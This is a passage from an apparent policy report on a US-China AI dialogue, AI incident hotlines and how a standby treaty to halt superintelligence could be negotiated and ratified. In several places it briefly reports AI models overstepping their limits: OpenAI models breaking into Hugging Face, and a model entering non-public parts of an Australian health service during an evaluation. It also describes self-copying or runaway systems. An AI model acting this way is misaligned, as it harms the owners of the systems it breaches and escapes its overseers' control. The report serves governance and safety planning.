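| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

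The two summaries match closely, which is good evidence that officials had negotiated the wording. The most visible difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. This would cause trouble in a halt agreement, because MIRI's model treaty bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could destroy humanity, while an American official might now use the same word for a chatbot.

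Neither summary sets a date for opening the channel or requires anyone to answer a message. Berkowitz points out that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report. On September 28 Guo said that China was willing to continue the talks but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

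### What happened in November 2026

On November 10 Bessent said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had not announced a date for the next exchange. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert.

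Trump and Xi met for an hour on November 19. Xi called for closer communication on the security risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese account mentions neither a session of the AI dialogue nor the incident channel. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. The same day, Trump spoke against strong regulation of AI.

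Bessent gave the most specific result on November 20, when he said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That is broader than the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons, but it concerns how armies use AI and would not limit what companies train.

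By December 5, neither government had announced a separate November session of the AI dialogue. Officials may have met privately, or both governments may count the Shenzhen conversation as the promised exchange. Neither government had announced that the incident channel had opened, either. It is safest to treat the channel as agreed but not yet working, because even a line officials had quietly connected would be of limited use if AI companies did not know whom to call.

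The trade talks were moving faster. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that a new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on November 13, and that its working group on agriculture was due to meet soon. The same officials lead on trade and AI, so the AI talks have access to both presidents but are also exposed to trade disputes. The trade truce was due to expire on January 10, 2027, and the United States had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

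### Two Cold War lines that worked

During the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full. At the end of the crisis he had his acceptance read out on Moscow radio because that was faster than sending it through diplomats. In June 1963 the two governments signed an agreement to set up a direct link, which opened on August 30.

The hotline was a pair of teleprinters. Its designers preferred writing to speech because leaders might mishear an interpreter or speak in anger. The cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Each government wrote in its own language, and the receiving side translated. The machines encrypted messages with paper tapes, which each government prepared and delivered through its embassy in the other's capital. A forger would have needed a copy of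 the tape. Operators sent test messages every hour.

The line was first used seriously in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent a message on the first morning, and the two sides exchanged about twenty over the following days. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had to get the messages relayed to the White House. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake. President Johnson told Kosygin that the American aircraft heading for the ship were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have mistaken the flight for an attack on Egypt.

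Leaders cannot deal with every missile test, however. In 1987 the two countries agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Since 1988, duty officers there have exchanged notices around the clock. Most were routine reports that arms treaties required, such as advance notice of a missile launch. The notices used standard formats that were quick to translate and hard to misread. Under New START, the nuclear arms treaty that took effect in 2011, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notices before Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

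In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres for cyber incidents too, which is the closest precedent for an AI channel. The Obama administration used this arrangement in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. Russia received the message, but it is hard to tell whether it changed anything. A notification line can ensure that the other government has been told, but it works best when both sides want to avoid a misunderstanding and is much less useful when one of them is doing harm on purpose.

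### Calls that China did not answer

On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island of Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for eleven days. In the first hours, Chinese officials did not take calls from the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers personally. The two presidents had had a direct line since 1998, but it did not help Prueher reach the people dealing with the accident. Officials in Beijing probably did not want to speak before the leadership had settled on a position.

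On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The two defence ministries had opened a telephone link in 2008, but China declined the call. Its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. China had also suspended several military talks in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

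These failures call for different remedies. If officials stay silent because they have no instructions, governments can give them standing permission to acknowledge a message and answer basic questions. If a government stays silent as a protest, better procedures will not make it answer, so a halt agreement should not depend on a reply. If either country can start a short freeze by giving notice, the notice should take effect when it reaches the other side's terminal. Otherwise a government could delay the freeze by ignoring the message.

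Military contacts between China and the US had improved by late 2026. The two armed forces held the fourth meeting of their crisis communication working group in Washington on November 2 and 3, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). Such meetings build familiarity, but they don't guarantee that China would answer a call during a crisis over Taiwan, when an AI accident would also be easiest to mistake for an attack.

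### What an AI incident channel would need

Each government has to name an office that is open at all hours, and neither has an obvious candidate. Asia Society calls the problem an "expertise-authority gap". In the United States, most of the government's experience in testing frontier models is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body in the Commerce Department. CAISI cannot control the release of a model, and companies work with it voluntarily. The National Security Agency has far more influence, but it is an intelligence agency that also conducts cyber operations, which makes it an awkward partner for Beijing. The Treasury leads the talks but has a small staff and little background in AI. China has at least seven civilian and military bodies with some claim to responsibility for AI, but none has clear authority to evaluate frontier models.

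The simplest arrangement may be for duty officers at the State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry to receive messages, as the State Department already does for nuclear notices, and to call specialists from a list at any hour. AI companies would also need a way to reach the duty officers, since a government cannot warn anyone about an incident that the developer has not reported.

Authentication matters more for AI than it did in 1963 because software can now imitate a president's voice, and a false warning could set off a freeze or a military alert. Written messages with encryption keys exchanged in person would be safer than a video call. The link should also have a backup outside the public internet, in case the runaway system is on the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit, has a project called CATALINK to build a resilient communications system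 for such crises. On the last day of Xi's visit, its staff members Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote about the planned incident line in *Before the first AI crisis*, whose full title calls for "a habit of talking".

Translation is easier if most of a message is already translated. Officials could prepare forms in both languages with blanks for the time, the model, the networks affected and the steps already taken. They would first have to agree on what to report. Christopher LaRoche, writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the two countries lack shared criteria for this and a common understanding of how to respond, as EconoTimes reported, so that one of them might take a technical failure for an attack. Experts could not agree on whether the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had gone "rogue", so categories should describe facts that an engineer can check.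 For example:

- an AI system is running on computers that its developer does not control
- an AI system has entered networks in the other country without its government's orders
- someone has stolen the weights of a model above an agreed level
- a government is about to order its developers to stop training

Even this list leaves gaps. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The September summaries don't indicate whether the United States should tell China about an incident in a third country. Secrecy is another obstacle, because a presidential order of June 2026 set up a classified test of which models have dangerous cyber capabilities, and American officials could not simply share that threshold with Beijing. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution,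 said cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

The officer who receives a warning also needs authority to act on it. A useful minimum would be authority to acknowledge the message within an hour, alert the companies and network operators concerned, and send a first factual reply the same day. Governments could authorise these steps in advance because they involve no concessions. Stopping a training run is a much bigger decision, which leaders would make.

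Drills would show whether these arrangements work. The hourly tests on the hotline checked the equipment, but an AI drill should also test the people. Without warning the duty officers of the timing, one government could send the other a mock report that a model had copied itself to servers in the receiving country. The drill would measure how long it took to find someone who understood the message and someone who could decide what to do.

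### Which forum could keep a halt text current?

The most useful model is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in December 1972 to oversee their first strategic arms agreements. The most important of these was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. The commission met privately in Geneva at least twice a year, with a commissioner and a small staff from each side. It could examine suspected violations, work out how to dismantle weapons, and consider amendments.

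Private meetings let each side raise a complaint without first accusing the other in public. In 1975 the United States asked about a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking missiles in tests, which the treaty forbade. The activity stopped soon afterwards. Soviet delegates complained that covers over American missile silos blocked their satellites' view, and the United States made the covers smaller. In 1978 the two sides agreed on what it meant to test equipment "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty had left vague.

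The commission did worse when a violation was deliberate or the stakes were high. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. Updating the treaty could also be slow. In 1993 delegates began discussing how to separate permitted defences against short-range missiles from forbidden ones against long-range missiles. They did not agree until 1997, and the agreement never took effect. If researchers keep cutting the computation needed for training to a third each year, a compute threshold that took four years to revise would by then be 81 times too high.

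An AI commission would therefore have to meet more often, perhaps every three months, and have power to adjust technical limits without a new treaty. The new US-China dialogue is the closest thing to an existing forum for it. The dialogue's stated purpose is only to exchange views, but if officials compared methods for testing models, as Bessent expected, they would do some of the groundwork for a halt agreement. They could also set up a working group of engineers and lawyers to keep an unsigned agreement up to date. Neither president would have to endorse a halt for that, though Trump would have to tolerate officials drafting one. Asia Society expects the whole process to take at least one to two years and to produce several layers of technical and political contacts instead of a single arms-control treaty.

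The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, together with a scientific panel of 40 experts. The dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Every member state can take part, and China wants the UN to have the leading role. But the dialogue is annual, covers only non-military AI, and ends with a non-binding summary by the co-chairs. The United States was one of two countries to vote against the appointment of the panel's members. The dialogue could give other governments a hearing, and the panel's reports could supply evidence on which capabilities are becoming dangerous. But the forum is too large and meets too rarely to revise a compute threshold.

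Unofficial talks between scientists can start sooner because they don't need government approval. During the Cold War, the Pugwash conferences brought Soviet and Western scientists together. In September 1962, Soviet and American participants proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests, and Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. The technical proposal had reached both leaders within three months, but it didn't settle the political dispute, and the test ban talks then stalled over the number of human inspections.

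The nearest equivalent for AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, including one against AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. In Venice that September, they called on states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies by having national safety authorities agree on incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. These measures would cover a good part of a standby agreement.

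These scientists are the people most likely to keep a halt text current while governments are unwilling to. A group of twenty could review the thresholds, the list of restricted research and the inspection methods twice a year and publish the changes. They cannot see classified evaluations or make promises for a government, and the Chinese participants may have less freedom to criticise official policy. Their text would be much more useful in a crisis if officials from both countries had observed the reviews, because someone in each government would then know its contents.

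## Should the United States and China agree first, or many states together?

The United States and China probably have to agree first, because their companies train nearly all of the most capable models. An agreement between the two would not be enough for long, though. Advanced AI chips and the machines that make them come mostly from Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and a company that had to stop work in California or Hangzhou could try to move to another country.

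Some would start with a different group of countries. Amodei wants democracies to coordinate with each other before they try to reach terms with China. The British government hopes that the G20, a forum of large economies, will agree on AI safety in 2027, and China prefers to work through the United Nations. Most of these plans are for safety standards or a slowdown, but they matter for a halt because governments in a crisis would probably turn to a group that already meets.

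### Starting with the United States and China

MIRI's model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is the most detailed plan of this kind. The United States and China could add other countries to their Executive Council if those countries have significant power or special leverage over AI. MIRI would keep the council small, because every extra member makes the agreement slower to change. Ordinary membership would be open to as many countries as possible.

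MIRI expects nearly all other states to follow, some of them reluctantly. Its Technical Governance Team, which wrote the treaty, has explained how the coalition would get them to join. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful AI work, and poorer countries would get technical help and pay less towards monitoring. States outside the coalition could not buy advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and members might ban imports of their AI services.

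The team wants an agreement with at least as many members as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has about 190. That treaty is a mixed precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union both sponsored it, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined and all three built nuclear weapons.

MIRI proposes introducing the agreement in phases. Governments would first disclose information and build confidence in each other, then develop ways to verify compliance, and take on binding commitments gradually. The large economies would join early and do much of the initial monitoring. Monitoring costs most at the start, when there are many outsiders to watch and few members to share the work. In a standby agreement, the early phases could take place before activation.

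The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described a disastrous race to superintelligence, proposed a broader deal in July 2026. It called for an agreement "between all major world powers", Axios' *First look* reported. The United States and China would carry out a verified slowdown that delayed superintelligence until 2040. Companies in several countries would keep advancing, but slowly and in the open.

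*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes "Plan A", a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. Governments would prohibit sudden leaps driven by automated AI research, and developers would publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers would stay private. This openness would help inspectors during a halt because they would already know what normal work at a training site looked like. But the plan is also meant to spread AI power across more companies and countries, which would give inspectors more places to check, and the published training methods could help a country outside the deal.

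Both plans depend on two governments that distrust each other. Wagman thinks they can still agree if they leave out privacy, censorship and military use, where their values differ, and deal only with catastrophes that neither wants. Each would restrain its companies only if it was confident the other was doing the same. Perfect verification is impossible, so Wagman would settle for a high enough chance of catching cheaters, and severe enough consequences for them, that complying is the better choice.

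The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in their September talks. The governments instead agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel.

### Starting with democracies

Amodei's plan moves from companies to democratic countries and then to authoritarian ones. By November 2026, he was describing the last step as American coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The plan is for pacing AI development, but governments could negotiate a halt in the same order.

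The reason for the order is the American lead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and disputes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei fears that if they slowed more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them, run risks that American companies avoid, and give China the means to dominate democracies militarily.

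Democracies also control most of the chip supply. Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, in a couple of plants, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Two South Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the fast memory that the chips need.

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have coordinated quickly before. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China. By the end of January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to impose similar controls, which took effect between July and September. The three countries did not need a treaty, but their agreement restricted what their companies could sell to a rival and did not require anyone to stop their own AI research.

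A halt by democracies alone would leave out China, the country most likely to overtake them. Democracies could try to extend their lead by further restricting China's access to chips, and Anthropic has argued that export controls work. In its view, Chinese laboratories have stayed close only because of their talent, loopholes in the controls, and "distillation", which means illicitly extracting advances from American models. Anthropic would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

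Bauschard doubts that a lead in AI models translates directly into national power, which also depends on factories, energy and supply chains. A large American lead might even be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report that warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the companies' work before the advantage became permanent.

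Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that a closed group cannot govern risks that cross its borders. Amodei's plan eventually includes China, so the objection applies mainly to a coalition that never does. But if democracies agreed on every term before approaching Beijing, Chinese negotiators would receive a finished text written by their rivals. China would probably reopen it, and the time saved in drafting would be lost.

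### Starting with many states

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement in September 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. On November 30 Burnham told a committee of MPs that countries should agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

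- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it

The closest of these to a halt is the ability to step in, but the announcement leaves open who would step in and what they could stop. Britain's AI Security Institute, which is also offering its expertise to other countries, was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 met in Miami in December. If G20 members agreed on how to test a model or describe an incident, the drafters of a halt agreement could reuse those definitions.

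Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who brought the G20 together after the 2008 financial crisis, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico analysis. It describes the task as difficult because of American reservations, Chinese ambitions and disagreements inside the British government. The first step would be to agree on technical standards. Brown also had an advantage that Burnham lacks, because every large economy was already in trouble when its leaders met.

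The G20 would be a useful size. Its members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, so it would cover almost the whole chip supply chain, apart from Taiwan. But it works by consensus, cannot make binding law and has no inspectors.

The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, proposes a broader agreement, a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk. Countries would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on ways to respond together. Ambassador Thomas Greminger, who heads the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports the compact in the centre's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He cites two recent treaties, the UN Convention against Cybercrime and the treaty on protecting the high seas, as proof that states can still cooperate.

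The cybercrime convention and the high seas treaty both took a long time. The General Assembly decided to negotiate the cybercrime convention in December 2019 and adopted it five years later. Countries had discussed protecting the high seas for more than a decade before formal negotiations opened in 2018, and the treaty entered into force in January 2026.

An agreement could build on some common ground. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* notes that Shanghai AI Lab's framework requires tests for extreme risks before a model's release, the Emirati company G42 increases its scrutiny as models become more capable, and the EU imposes duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. However, states would find it harder to agree to halt development when a test finds a danger than to agree to test for the same dangers.

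### What China has said it wants

China's official documents favour governing AI through the United Nations. The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which its foreign ministry published in October 2023, supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 again favours the UN as the main channel. That month China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it hoped to host in Shanghai.

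These positions suit China's interests. Many developing countries in the UN share China's complaints about Western export controls, whereas China would have no vote in talks among American allies. But China also agreed to a bilateral AI dialogue in September 2026, so its preference for the UN does not rule out a deal with the United States. China might want the UN to endorse such a deal afterwards.

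The American government has been much less willing to work through large groups. In February 2025 about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. China and most of the world could therefore join a UN agreement on AI without the United States, which has the most advanced models.

### How much time each group could gain

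A coalition can safely maintain a halt only until the best developer outside it catches up. MIRI estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, close to Finke's 2026 figure of seven. Britain, France and Japan would add very little time by joining an American halt, because the nearest competitor would still be Chinese.

MIRI estimates that a halt by the United States and China without wider enforcement would last a couple of years, or roughly four times as long. These are estimates of how soon an outsider could match today's best models. MIRI accepts that it is unclear how long it would then take to build superintelligence.

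The distribution of computing power is another reason to start with these two countries. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. The estimate covered only a fraction of the world's AI chips, so the true shares could differ. Bauschard cites counts in which the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though most data centres do not train frontier models.

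Together the two countries would have about 90% of the computing power in Epoch's data. The remaining 10% is still a lot, since 10,000 H100 chips could reach MIRI's training limit in little more than a day, by its assumptions. Some of the largest sites planned abroad, such as the one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and G42 announced for the United Arab Emirates in 2025, depend on American companies. A US-China agreement should therefore cover each country's companies wherever they operate.

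| | United States and China first | Democracies first | Many states first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Only two governments, but little trust | Quick among allies, then a second negotiation with China | Slow if every member has a veto |
| Leading developers | American and Chinese | American, with smaller British and European ones | All of them, if both the United States and China join |
| Chip supply | Needs Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Mostly under control from the start | Mostly under control if those places take part |
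| Work moving elsewhere | To third countries, which might catch up in about two years | Chinese developers catch up in about six months | The smallest risk, if nearly every country joins |
| Legitimacy | Weak until others can join | Weak outside the democracies | The strongest |

AI development could also move to a country outside the agreement if that country hired researchers from member states. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so even a handful could help it a great deal. Under MIRI's treaty, members would forbid their citizens and companies to fund, teach, host or equip banned research anywhere in the world. They would also pay for former AI developers to work on safer research, which would make it more expensive for another country to recruit them. The United States and China would each have to trust the other to prosecute its own citizens.

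Large groups are slow to agree when every member has a veto. For example, if each government independently had a 95% chance of accepting a text, the chance that two governments would both accept it would be 0.95², or about 90%. The chance that all 21 members of the G20 (nineteen countries, the EU and the African Union) would accept it would be 0.95²¹, or about 34%. Real governments influence each other, however, and neither the United States nor China is anywhere near 95% likely to accept a halt.

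If governments negotiate a standby agreement years before a crisis, they have time for a long argument over who joins and who pays, though nobody knows how many years remain. They won't have that time on the day of activation, so it makes sense to have many members but require the consent of very few to start the halt.

### Syria, 2013: from two states to the Security Council

The removal of Syria's chemical weapons shows how quickly a deal between two powers can become a binding multilateral decision. On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. President Obama threatened air strikes and asked Congress to authorise them.

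On September 9 the US secretary of state, John Kerry, told reporters in London that Syria could avoid an attack by giving up all its chemical weapons within a week, but said Syria was not about to do so. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea the same day, and Syria welcomed it. Kerry and Lavrov met in Geneva on September 12 and announced a framework two days later. Syria would have a week to list its weapons, and the aim was to eliminate them by mid-2014.

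Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention on September 14 and promised to apply it provisionally during the usual thirty-day wait before it took effect. On September 27, the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, adopted a timetable for destroying the weapons. The UN Security Council made the timetable binding a few hours later, 13 days after the framework and 37 days after the attack. Inspectors reached Damascus on October 1, and the last of about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals left the country in June 2014.

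Much of the preparation was already done. The convention defined the banned weapons and the inspectors' rights, and the OPCW had trained inspectors. Kerry and Lavrov mainly had to agree on how to apply these rules faster than usual. American and Russian officials had also been discussing Syria's stockpile for about a year, and in early 2013 American engineers had started building a portable plant to neutralise chemical agents. The decisions then went to the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council and the 15-member UN Security Council, so the two governments did not need to persuade every UN member.

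The politics were unusually favourable too. Obama avoided a vote in Congress that he might have lost, and Russia protected its ally from an attack. Syria was much weaker than either the United States or Russia. Most importantly, neither sponsor had to give up any of its own weapons.

In an AI halt, the United States and China would have to stop their own companies, and nobody could threaten them with military strikes as Obama threatened Syria in 2013. There is also no AI equivalent of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Governments could create one in advance through a standby agreement, but they could not create the political conditions for a halt.

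The Syrian case is a better guide to what might happen after the United States and China had halted. If a company in a third country then started a large training run, the two governments could agree on terms in days, offer that country access to their computing clusters, threaten to cut off its chip supply, and send inspectors from an existing body.

Even then the country might cheat. Syria kept some of its chemical weapons, and a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than eighty people in April 2017. The 2013 resolution provided for measures if Syria broke the rules, but imposing them required another vote, which Russia could veto. A copy of a model's weights would be far easier to hide than a tonne of chemicals.

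### Who gets a say

About four in five people live outside the United States and China. They would share the danger from an AI system that escaped control, and a halt might delay medicines or economic growth that they need more than Americans do. If the two governments negotiated alone, they could exempt their own military projects or write terms that kept everyone else permanently behind.

Supporters of a bilateral start can reply that an effective halt protects everyone, and that most countries have no frontier developer to stop. Other governments could consent later by joining. But governments tend to resent being handed a text that others have already finished. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the main terms of an accord in a small meeting. Several countries, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan,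 objected to its content and to how a few leaders had produced it. The conference worked by consensus, so it only "took note" of the accord instead of adopting it. Governments brought most of its substance into the UN process a year later.

Copenhagen and Syria suggest that a text written by a few powers is more likely to be adopted by a small council than by a conference where every country has a veto. But the Copenhagen accord also affected every country's economy, while the Syria decision imposed duties mainly on that country, which had already accepted them.

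Countries negotiating in a large group could limit vetoes by voting, as they did for the Mine Ban Treaty. For an AI halt, majority voting would help against countries that only wanted to delay, but not against the United States and China, whose participation matters most.

### A two-state text that others can join

The United States and China could prepare a halt agreement the way the United States and the Soviet Union prepared the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On August 24, 1967, the two superpowers submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee of eighteen countries in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. Over the following months, countries without nuclear weapons obtained stronger promises on peaceful nuclear energy, a duty to negotiate disarmament, and regular review conferences. The General Assembly endorsed the text in June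 1968 by 95 votes to 4, and the treaty entered into force in March 1970.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took about ten months to go from joint US-Soviet drafts to an endorsed text, and another 21 to enter into force. Other states had a real influence on the terms, though many still complain that the nuclear powers did not keep their side of the bargain. The three governments that wrote the Limited Test Ban Treaty opened it to all states but brought it into force among themselves first. A halt agreement could combine the two methods by taking effect as soon as the United States and China ratified it, while a wider group negotiated the conditions for joining.

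A bilateral understanding can also prepare the way for a separate, larger treaty. In November 2014 the United States and China jointly announced their climate targets, thirteen months before nearly every country adopted the Paris Agreement.

Governments can divide the work between a two-country dialogue and a larger group. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. At the same time, countries with national AI institutes would work together on guidelines for automated AI research and on verification technology. Britain could take part in this work whether or not the Manchester Compact succeeded.

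Another example is the Financial Action Task Force, a small group whose standards spread far beyond its members. The G7 countries created it in 1989 to fight money laundering. It began with sixteen members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to follow its recommendations. Countries with seriously weak controls can end up on a public list, which makes banks wary of dealing with them. The recommendations are not a treaty, and compliance is uneven. A halt coalition could similarly publish a list of places that refused to register large chip clusters, and chip suppliers could stop selling to them.

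G20 members could make a narrower promise not to host training runs that another member had ordered its companies to stop. Most members would give up little by agreeing, and companies would lose some of the best places to move to. Taiwan is not a G20 member, so it would need a separate arrangement.

Drafters would still have to decide what rights new members get. Letting each one veto activation would make the agreement harder to use every time another country joined, but countries with their own developers or chip factories might stay out if they had no say. As a compromise, the United States and China could start a halt, and a larger council that included the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would vote on extending it beyond ninety days, though the two founders might want to keep a veto over extensions too.

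The agreement would also need a rule for countries that join after activation, because they could have spent the previous weeks training the kind of model that existing members had to abandon. It could require a late joiner to lock away, under inspection, any covered model trained since the halt began, before the country received access to the coalition's chips.

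## How could national legislatures approve a halt agreement in advance?

A legislature could approve a finished standby agreement whose halt duties do not yet apply, or pass a law that lets the government conclude a halt agreement later on stated conditions. Either would complete the slowest domestic step, legislative approval, before an emergency. New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took 303 days from signature to enter into force. Its extension in 2021 took eight days, because the US Senate had already accepted a clause that allowed one.

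Getting approval early is easier than keeping it. A later president can probably withdraw the United States from any agreement, however Congress approved it, and a later legislature can repeal what an earlier one passed.

### Three American routes

In international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty. American lawyers use the word only for agreements that the Senate approves by two thirds of the members present. They call the rest executive agreements. *International Law and Agreements*, a report for Congress (Mulligan 2023), cites estimates that these make up more than 90% of US international agreements.

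The United States approved New START as a treaty. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it on April 8, 2010, and Obama sent it to the Senate on May 13. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 14 votes to 4 in September. The full Senate began its debate on December 14 and consented eight days later by 71 votes to 26, six more than it needed. The treaty took effect on February 5, 2011, when the two governments exchanged their ratifications. The Senate took more than seven months to consent even though the previous treaty, START, had expired in December 2009, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. For the fourteen months between the two treaties, neither country had a treaty right to inspect the other's long-range weapons.

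The US Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president cannot ratify a treaty without accepting them. The Senate could approve a standby treaty but require another vote before activation, which would remove most of the benefit of approving it early.

The second route is for both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law. Formally, this needs only simple majorities, but opponents in the Senate can usually prolong debate until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. This route may therefore need only seven fewer Senate votes than a treaty, and it also needs the approval of the House of Representatives. Congress used it for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). Opponents argued in court that NAFTA should have been a treaty, but an appeals court held that this was a political question that judges could not decide.

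In 1972, approving an arms agreement by statute took longer than approving one as a treaty, although the statute had the lower voting threshold. On May 26, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the SALT I Interim Agreement, a five-year freeze on missile launchers. The Senate approved the treaty on August 3. The interim agreement had to pass both houses of Congress. Senator Henry Jackson added demands about future negotiations, and the statute did not become law until the end of September. Both agreements took effect on October 3.

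A president can also conclude an agreement alone, under the office's constitutional powers. The 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War was made this way and took effect the day it was signed. This route is the fastest, but it has the weakest legal basis for a halt. Courts are more likely to accept such an agreement if Congress has supported it or stayed silent, and they might not accept one that Congress opposed.

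The three routes also differ in their domestic legal effect. A treaty can have the same rank as a federal law, but only if courts can apply its terms directly. Many treaty terms do not meet this condition, so they commit the United States to other countries without binding American companies until Congress legislates. A law approving an agreement can both consent to the halt and give officials the power to order developers to stop. An agreement made by the president alone gives officials no new powers over developers.

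The State Department lists eight factors for choosing how to approve an international agreement. Several of them, including the risks to the country as a whole and the need for new legislation, weigh against a president approving a halt alone. Urgency and a short duration weigh in favor, so a ninety-day halt would be easier to defend as an executive agreement than a halt meant to last for decades.

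### Would the arms control statute apply?

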